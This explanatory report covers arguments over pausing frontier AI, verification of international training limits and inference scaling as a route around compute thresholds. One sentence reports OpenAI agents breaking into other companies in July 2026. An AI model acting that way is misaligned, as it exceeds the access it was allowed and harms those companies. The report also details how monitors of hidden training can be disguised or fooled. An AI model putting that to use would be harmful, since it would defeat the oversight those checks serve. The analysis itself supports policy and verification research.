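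### Keeping the lead over China

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea within days, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, as Qi (2026) reported for a Chinese state newspaper in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

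A treaty could hold back the United States more than China even if both signed it. An American company that broke the limits would have to hide this from its own employees, journalists and the courts, and the Chinese government has far more control over all three. If China cheated and the United States didn't, the United States could fall behind in a technology that decides wars. Amodei shares some of this worry, writing that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". IFP also says policies should not systematically disadvantage the more cautious countries.

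*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical model of why a government might race even if it thought the race could end in disaster. In the model, if a country expects its rival to go ahead whatever it does, waiting doesn't make a catastrophe any less likely. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the country's decision, and it goes ahead whenever the prize is large enough.

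This result depends on the rival going ahead regardless, which a treaty would try to change. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, but it would also stop Chinese development and let American inspectors verify that it had stopped. The officials' argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but weaker against an agreement whose violations each side could detect in time.

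The same argument undermines advice from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. He told companies that fear their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). A company that did so would lose ground to its competitors, just as officials fear the country would if it slowed down.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that racing would make the United States safer. At most one country can win, and it might be China. They don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet, so an American sprint could create the competition that officials fear. A race could also lead to war, because governments can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and two countries might enter a crisis each expecting to win. Even the winner would gain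 little if it lost control of the system it had built.

That last point matters most, because a lead could be well worth protecting if Trump is right that robots won't take over the world, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, the winner could lose everything along with everyone else.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals could restrain each other without a treaty. They think a moratorium would lack enforcement and expect states to rely on threats. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate.

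*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country that alone had superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could never rule this out, so they would try to sabotage the project first. They could do so because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

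A worried state might start by secretly disrupting a rival's AI work, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally threaten to bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss these steps in advance, so that nobody mistakes a warning for the start of a war. Their clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Other triggers could stay vague. American generals, for example, have indicated that they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

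These threats work only if each government can find the other's large data centres, tell whether people or AI systems are doing the research there, and judge how close the project is to superintelligence. After bombing a data centre, it also has to find out whether the project survived, because a copy of the weights could survive in another city.

Governments might not have enough time to do any of this. David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, argues that AI recursively improving AI could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say the process would take months to years. If Abecassis is right, governments would have to act earlier and on weaker evidence, which would make them more likely to attack a harmless project.

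Governments might also be afraid to attack. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The danger would grow if countries learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only remaining threat. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls that situation dangerously unstable.

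Another weakness is that sabotage may not cost the loser enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails and the enemy retaliates, and I the cost of acting. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Suppose a strike costs 1 unit to launch and has a 10% chance of working, and failure would bring retaliation that does 1,000 units of damage. Victory would have to be worth more than 9,010 units to justify the strike. For a bid for superintelligence with the same cost and a 10% chance of escaping sabotage, the prize would have to be worth only 10 units if failure lost nothing beyond the money already spent. A government that expected the prize to be world domination would probably value it at far more than that.

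Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by nuclear standards, because it works by stopping a project rather than by retaliation. They also think it could help even if it didn't prevent superintelligence altogether. The threat might push a country towards less risky methods, or make it divert money from research to protection. If the country ignored every warning, its rivals could escalate further, which would raise D but also bring them closer to war.

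They expect MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. The more stable versions of MAIM include inspections and enforcement, and MIRI's draft treaty also allows sabotage and military strikes, so the two plans overlap a good deal. The treaty would have governments agree on limits before threatening anyone who broke them, whereas MAIM starts with threats that might lead to an agreement.

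### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that many AI executives and some of their fiercest critics wrongly expect superintelligence to transform society almost by itself. As a result, the executives promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics concentrate on slowing AI down.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to improve quickly and to change a great deal, but they think the pace of change will depend on people and organisations. A drug that AI finds quickly would still have to go through years of clinical trials. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as transformative but still "normal" technologies.

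They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on restricting access to them. They favour many different defences, of which alignment is only one. They think the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. IFP recommends more American spending on two kinds of resilience, cybersecurity and defences against biological threats, but treats this spending as an addition to pacing.

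Resilience may be getting less neglected. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that critical infrastructure in the United States is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. This finding is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it also weakens the idea that slow adoption will give society time to prepare.

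The evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research is mixed. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the papers by AI agents. IFP cites an Anthropic study in which the company's models became proficient within eight months at open-ended tasks from its technical staff's work. Both findings could be true, because doing those tasks is different from writing a paper that experts accept. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models.

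Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but don't think it is enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be much cheaper than the defences against them. Even where defenders might eventually win, as in cybersecurity, AI systems could attack critical infrastructure before anyone has secured it. IFP reports that models can already design working viral genomes and do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

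Slow institutions also delay good uses of AI more than bad ones, because a company needs approval to sell a new drug while a terrorist can release a virus without it. Slow adoption doesn't prevent harm from loss of control either. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies in July 2026 could do so without those companies adopting them.

Scher and colleagues go further and call it overwhelmingly likely that superintelligence would lead to at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against. They support this with possibilities, such as advanced nanotechnology, and it is hard to see how anyone could test the claim. A halt wouldn't remove the need for resilience either, because people could still misuse existing open-weight models.

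### Surveillance and concentrated power

A global regime would need powers that governments could abuse. Under MIRI's draft, officials would track chips and researchers. A government could use this information to deny computing power to its critics or to treat an unwelcome project as a violation. People couldn't escape a bad global law by moving abroad, as they sometimes can with a national one. The regime might also make the dominance of the United States and China permanent, because they would control its council from the start.

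Critics of Amodei worry about companies as well as governments. Stanciuc reports that Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Sacks accused him of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to protect established companies from newer rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that the commercial race is dangerous and that regulation can change it, but doesn't trust company heads to set the pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks and Karpf both distrust Amodei's motives, but only Sacks would leave safety to the companies.

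Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power much more. They expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. Control might then rest with one to ten people. If the system obeyed them, they could gain economic and military power that nobody could challenge. A halt would give governments time to prevent this. They suggest narrow powers, shared control and transparency to limit abuse of the agreement itself.

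This reply should appeal most to people who expect alignment to succeed. Scher and colleagues expect it to fail, and if it does, the ten people wouldn't be in control either. They also compare a danger that would begin as soon as the treaty took effect with a larger one that may never arrive. They point out that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, but this won't reassure anyone who thinks the government already has too much power.

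### Benefits lost or delayed

Limits on AI would also harm people by delaying medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt could mean many more deaths like that, even though MIRI's draft would still allow existing models and some specialised systems. The slowdown Amodei proposes would do much less harm than a halt, because he expects progress to continue and still seem fast.

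The loss might also be smaller than Amodei's forecast suggests. If clinical trials delay new treatments, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, a more capable model would save fewer lives in its first years. Hospitals could meanwhile make better use of the models they already have.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more capable AI would prevent half of those deaths, and suppose that building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a risk that a halt would remove. Going ahead would cost 800 million lives on average, and each year of the halt would cost 30 million:

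800 million ÷ 30 million ≈ 27 years

On these assumptions, a halt of up to 27 years would save lives overall. If the risk were 1%, the limit would be less than three years. People who disagree about the risk disagree about a fact, though nobody can measure it yet. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Someone who gives those people much weight would accept a far longer halt, and no discovery about AI could show that they were wrong to give them that weight.

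The other disputes also mix facts and values. The disputes about deterrence and resilience are mostly factual, but the one about power depends heavily on how much people value freedom from surveillance.

| Argument | What evidence could help settle | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| National lead | Whether China could cheat unnoticed, and whether the winner could control a superintelligence | How much worse it would be for a rival to dominate than for one's own country to do so |
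| Deterrence | Whether states could detect and stop a rival's project in time | Whether threatening attacks is an acceptable way to prevent a catastrophe |
| Resilience | How quickly AI's effects arrive, and whether defences can keep up | How much harm to accept while society adapts |
| Concentrated power | Whether a treaty or the present course would put more power in fewer hands | How much freedom to give up for safety |
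| Lost benefits | How large the benefits and risks are | How much future generations count |

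## Can secret training runs be detected?

Whether China, or any other country, could break a training limit unnoticed depends largely on how low the limit is. A run as large as today's biggest would be hard to hide, but one just above the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty would be far easier to hide.

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the problem into three tasks. Inspectors must find the AI chips that already exist, track new ones as factories make them, and check that nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden training. A failure at any of these could let a secret run through. The paper compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that most of the attention went to chips already under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models take less compute to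 train.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers, or ways to check what a country does with its AI chips. One uses the chip itself, two use devices outside it, and three rely on people.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its activity | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
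| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Physical signs of what the chips are doing | Technical problems remain, and the analysis probably needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report a violation | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Some people lie well |
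| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer, fully built, could in principle verify an agreement alone. Baker and colleagues want several because any one of them might have a flaw that only the cheating country knows about. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If three layers fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

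0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 3%

Layered detection helps much less if one trick defeats several layers at once. For example, a site that inspectors don't know about has no power meters or network taps. Unless its chips have built-in security features, only the three layers that rely on people remain.

Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared computing. For declared work, inspectors check that a company did what it reported. For undeclared work, they have to show that known data centres did nothing else and that no hidden ones exist. The plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it wasn't designed to catch a project that uses sixteen chips. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around the layers of verification that rely on chips and sensors until researchers have done much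 more work. Governments could start using the layers that rely on people sooner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of dozens of verification tools. "High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the tool needs some invention, probably less than a year's work for 200 experts. "Low" means the tool is especially difficult technically or close to impossible politically. The ratings assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings.

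Even a highly rated tool may not detect cheating. Satellite photography is rated highly and could be introduced in less than a year, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

### Finding chips that companies have already sold

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of all the chips, but it was looking for large data centres and used public sources, so governments could use legal powers and spies to find many more.

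To enforce a low limit on training compute, inspectors would have to find nearly all AI chips. If they located 99% of them, about 200,000 would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 20,000. One such cluster of H100s could exceed the draft treaty's ceiling in a day and a half.

Satellites can help with the largest sites, mainly because cooling equipment distinguishes data centres from other large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second:

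10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

A site just too small for reliable detection could therefore take only three days to complete a training run that MIRI's draft treaty bans. The same site would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Satellites are thus much more useful for enforcing a limit near the current frontier than MIRI's limit.

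There are also far more small sites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Thousands or tens of thousands use more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s need only about 20 kilowatts, so satellites are unlikely to identify the building that houses them.

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracing chips and use the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Owners would have to register their chips and report every sale, and inspectors would visit the declared sites to count the chips. They rate both measures highly, and both could start within a year, but countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

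Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site were missing, a random check of 60 would reveal it about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If only 1% of the chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips. At a site with 20,000 chips, 1% is 200 chips, more than twelve times the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Between visits, cameras and jointly guarded gates could make it harder to move chips in or out. Nuclear arms-control treaties have used similar monitoring.

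Smuggled chips are harder to trace because their owners won't register them. Scher and colleagues suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers to get inside smuggling networks, and that governments share what they learn with the international inspectors. Financial records could also help, since a large secret project has to pay for chips, buildings and staff.

The number of chips to trace is also growing quickly. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated the number of high-performance AI chips to be in the low millions. Epoch AI's later estimate is several times higher, though the two estimates may not cover exactly the same chips.

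### Keeping count of new chips

New chips are easier to track because they come from few places. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Frontier AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce, and most of these chips go through an advanced packaging process that TSMC dominates.

Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. The companies would document every transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work with today's supply chain. If it didn't, governments could stop production, since they would have to close only a handful of factories.

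A country could still try to build a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this infeasible today for frontier chips, because the factories are so large and complex. It would become easier if older or simpler chips were enough to train a dangerous model. Scher and Thiergart add that highly capable AI might help a country find another way to make chips.

The plan also requires every country with an advanced chip industry to take part. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If China refused to admit inspectors to its factories, other countries would have to either accept a gap in the count or try to stop Chinese production, by force or by cutting off equipment.

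### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers would narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart rate this method highly but expect it to take two to four years.

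The difficult part is making sure that the right chip sent the reply. Each chip would sign its messages with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand an attack by a government.

A stronger version would put a small secure processor beside the AI chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip was doing or stop it from working without a current licence. Inspectors could add this equipment to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart give the general approach a medium rating and estimate that it would take two to five years, though they think the simplest versions might take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

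If such a device worked well enough, it would enforce the rules wherever the chip was, so inspectors wouldn't need to know the chip's location. But both countries would have to trust its design, and inspectors couldn't add it to chips they had never found.

Inspectors could limit large training runs without new chips by dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they would be much less useful for training a large model together, because the thousands of chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly. Scher and Thiergart rate this measure highly and estimate that it would take less than a year. It might restrict legitimate work with images or video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train models over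 slow connections.

As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off. It would be easy to verify that they stayed off, but hospitals and businesses might depend on the chips by then.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power meters might show whether a data centre is training a model without giving inspectors access to its code or weights. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate in step for a fraction of a second, exchange results, and begin again. They use roughly 30% less power during the exchange, so the facility's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve users have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

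Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. They had no recordings from real AI data centres, so all their detection results come from simulated power data.

The rhythm is hard to follow because its speed changes. Each step waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or busy network link can delay the whole run. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs when the speed was steady, but only 23% when it varied moderately. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a rhythm that continues from one piece to the next while gradually changing speed.

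When the operator did not try to hide training runs, this method detected at least 96% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

A 1% false-alarm rate is still too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a facility that obeyed the rules would set off about three false alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues therefore developed a second test that combines the evidence from a whole day, with a target of one false alarm per thousand facilities. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, this test gave three false alarms.

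Eight ways of disguising training were also tested, and most had little effect on the new method. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. It caught 44% within the first hour and 75% within six hours. Nearly all the runs that escaped would also have escaped a longer test.

This disguise didn't slow the chips down, but it made training less efficient. In small experiments on a real chip, the operator needed 93% more compute to get an equally good model. With another version, the operator needed 267% more, and the test caught every run that used it within six hours. These experiments used a model with only 30 million weights, so the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

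A 93% increase in cost may not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should aim to make cheating more than a hundred times as costly, because a state might spend billions of dollars on a secret project. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, they would offset the 93% increase in about seven months. The risk of detection is probably the stronger deterrent, since a government would know that inspectors would probably notice a secret run on its first day.

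An alarm wouldn't prove that anyone had broken the rules. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five other kinds of computing with a rhythm similar to that of training, and their detection rules labelled each one as training at least 97% of the time. The agreement might also permit some training, such as small adjustments to existing models. Inspectors would need another way to find out what had caused the alarm.

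Published measurements of data centres and chips give some support to the simulation of training. The simulation of inference has less support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it from descriptions of how companies serve their models and haven't checked it against real power data. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the method could raise many more false alarms.

### Measuring closer to the chip

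Two other studies from 2026 used real hardware and measured individual chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded the chip training and running 17 language models and doing 25 kinds of non-AI work. From five seconds of data, their program could usually tell whether the chip was training a model, running one, or doing non-AI work.

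Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, to detect hidden training. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip and spent five rounds improving both the detector and the disguises meant to defeat it.

| | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
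|---|---|---|---|
| Where they measured | The whole facility | One chip's power cables | Inside each chip |
| Readings per second | At least 2 | 10 million | 1 |
| Data | Simulated | Real, from one chip | Real, from nine models of chip |
| Main result | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected | 97% accuracy | 98.2% accuracy |
| Against the hardest disguises | 87% of runs caught over a day | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test | 43–87% accuracy |
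| What inspectors must trust | Their own meter | Their own probe | Readings from the operator's chips |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study used different workloads and disguises. But both hardware studies support the idea that training leaves a recognisable physical trace. Gargiulo and Kulp also found that the four disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Rahman and Tajdari's approach would be the cheapest, since the chips already produce the readings. But an operator who controls the chips might falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-proof hardware that doesn't yet exist. An outside probe avoids this problem, but inspectors would have to install one on every chip and guard it. Meters for whole facilities would be much easier to introduce, so the lack of real data from them matters a great deal.

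All these detectors have to recognise training, even when it is disguised in ways their designers didn't anticipate. Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors instead record a data centre's chips doing permitted work and later investigate anything that looked different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran a first test of this approach on an H200. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

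The results depend on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out one kind of permitted work entirely, the alarm stayed on almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But with another kind of incomplete recording, the method missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign of the failure. An operator could also corrupt the recording on purpose. Inspectors could test the alarm by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this wouldn't expose every corrupted recording.

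The method also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would produce more than 2,000 an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting, and nobody has yet shown how well that works.

### How much hidden computing a meter can rule out

Some agreements would limit the amount of computing, so inspectors would need to know how much was used, not only whether training was taking place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a data centre's electricity use alone reveals surprisingly little about how much computing it has done.

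The same energy use can correspond to very different amounts of computing because some operations need much more energy than others. Of the operations Kimpson and colleagues measured on an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive used about 25 times as much energy as the least. In the worst case, energy metering couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some types of operation run faster than the type used to define capacity. A real operator might not be able to reach this upper limit, but the researchers constructed an example that hid at least 41%.

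Inspectors who could also repeat some of the declared work, and who knew more about how the chips were running, could reduce the upper limit to 5.9%. That would be a large improvement, but 5.9% of a big data centre is still a lot of computing. If the figure also held for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, the time in which 10^24 operations could go unnoticed would be:

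10^24 ÷ (0.059 × 20,000 × 10^15) ≈ 850,000 seconds, or about 10 days

For 10^26 operations it would be nearly three years. Power accounting could therefore help enforce a high limit on training, but inspectors would have to rely on other evidence to enforce a low one.

### People who know about the project

Any researcher, technician or supplier who knows about a secret project could report it. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews would probably be effective, and governments already use both in other fields.

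The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, and they decide independently. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If each person working on a secret training run had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87% with 200 people and about 10% with ten. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a large national project than a small laboratory with a few dozen chips. But their decisions wouldn't really be independent. If a government threatened their families or convinced them that the project was vital to the country's survival, all 200 might stay silent.

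Scher and colleagues are hopeful because they expect states to sign a strict agreement only when many people are worried about AI, and some of those people would work on any secret project. This is plausible for researchers who think superintelligence could kill everyone, but less likely for staff chosen because they don't.

Interviews let inspectors question people who wouldn't come forward themselves. If employees' accounts of a project differ, inspectors can ask for documents or visit the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other country's permission, but a government may be unwilling to reveal how it learned of a violation, which makes it harder to convince others.

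### What nobody has tested

The most useful next experiment would be to measure the power draw of a real data centre while it trains a large model. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but don't yet have the equipment. Testing a single chip is a poor substitute. On one A100, the rhythm of training changed the power draw by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. Real facilities also contain cooling systems, power supplies and other computers that could blur the signal.

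Training spread across many sites could be a more serious problem. The power study looked for one main run behind one meter, with its chips working in step. Nobody knows how well the method would work if each site did only a small part of the training, or if the sites weren't synchronized. Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. They think inspectors may have to monitor sites with only a few hundred chips, which would greatly increase the number of companies inspected.

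An undeclared site would have no meter. IFP's proposed contest would let teams cheat on clusters that the other teams already know about. A harder exercise would be to hide a few hundred chips in an ordinary building and give investigators a year to find them, using sales records, electricity data and interviews. Governments could run this exercise in their own countries without signing an agreement, and the results would help them decide how low a limit they could enforce.

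## Why limits on training do not limit what models do in use

Even if inspectors caught every secret training run, people could still run finished models however they liked. A user can spend more computing power on a question and get a better answer. A company can run a huge number of copies of one model as agents that do AI research. Anyone can run an open-weight model on chips that inspectors don't know about. Secret training breaks the rules, but most of the proposals described so far would allow all of these uses. That makes inference the largest gap in agreements based on training compute.

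### Swapping training for inference

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains how a model below a training threshold could perform like one above it. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests a rule of thumb that counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective training compute = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and let it use 10,000 times more inference than usual on each question. That is four extra orders of magnitude:

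24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform about as well as one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. So a model at the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, well below the European threshold, could match one above President Biden's threshold of 10^26.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested this argument on public benchmark results during a fellowship at MIRI. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or about 25 times more, although these token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both figures are close to Ord's rule, which implies 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.4 orders of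 magnitude.

They disagree about how far this trade can go. Ruiloba Portilla doubts Ord's example because models stop improving after a certain number of tokens, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may reach that point long before using 10,000 times more inference.

### Whether the gains still flatten out

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord makes the same qualification, saying that current techniques often reach a plateau that extra compute cannot exceed, and that getting past it takes a lot of research and engineering. But he adds that companies were finding ways to use far more inference before reaching a plateau. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two different models.

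Evidence suggests that how much models gain from more compute in use depends heavily on the task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), letting them use many more tokens than testers usually allow and submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain | Models still improving at the extended limit |
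|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
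| Short hacking exercises | Not given | 50 million | Not given | All ten |
| A 32-step attack on a simulated network | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Three of five |

The gains varied a lot between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while newer models generally kept improving. The performance of Mythos Preview, the newest model tested on the 32-step attack, also levelled off, but only once it was completing a large share of the steps.

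Models also improved more with feedback, gaining 15.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam when they learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they didn't. A hacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because an attack either works or fails, while someone trying to make a pathogen has to do slow laboratory experiments to get it. Hacking may therefore be where inference scaling first undermines a training limit. An earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found no plateau in seven models, with each tenfold increase in inference bringing roughly the same improvement.

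Other researchers found plateaus much sooner. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) made five models keep working until they had used up a set budget. Most improved at first, then levelled off or got worse. Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns among models from every half-year period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before levelling off. That analysis didn't cover making repeated attempts and keeping only the best result.

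These findings can be reconciled because the agents that got worse had to keep the full history of their work, while McFadyen and colleagues replaced older parts of the history with summaries. The point at which a model's performance levels off therefore depends partly on the software around it, which people can improve without training anything.

Longer tasks take more tokens, which is easy to confuse with inference scaling, where extra tokens let a model do something it would otherwise fail at. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates the two. In areas where answers are easy to check, an eightfold increase in inference might, for example, double the length of task a model can manage. That would be a poor return, but a government or a criminal gang might still pay for it.

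### A million copies at once

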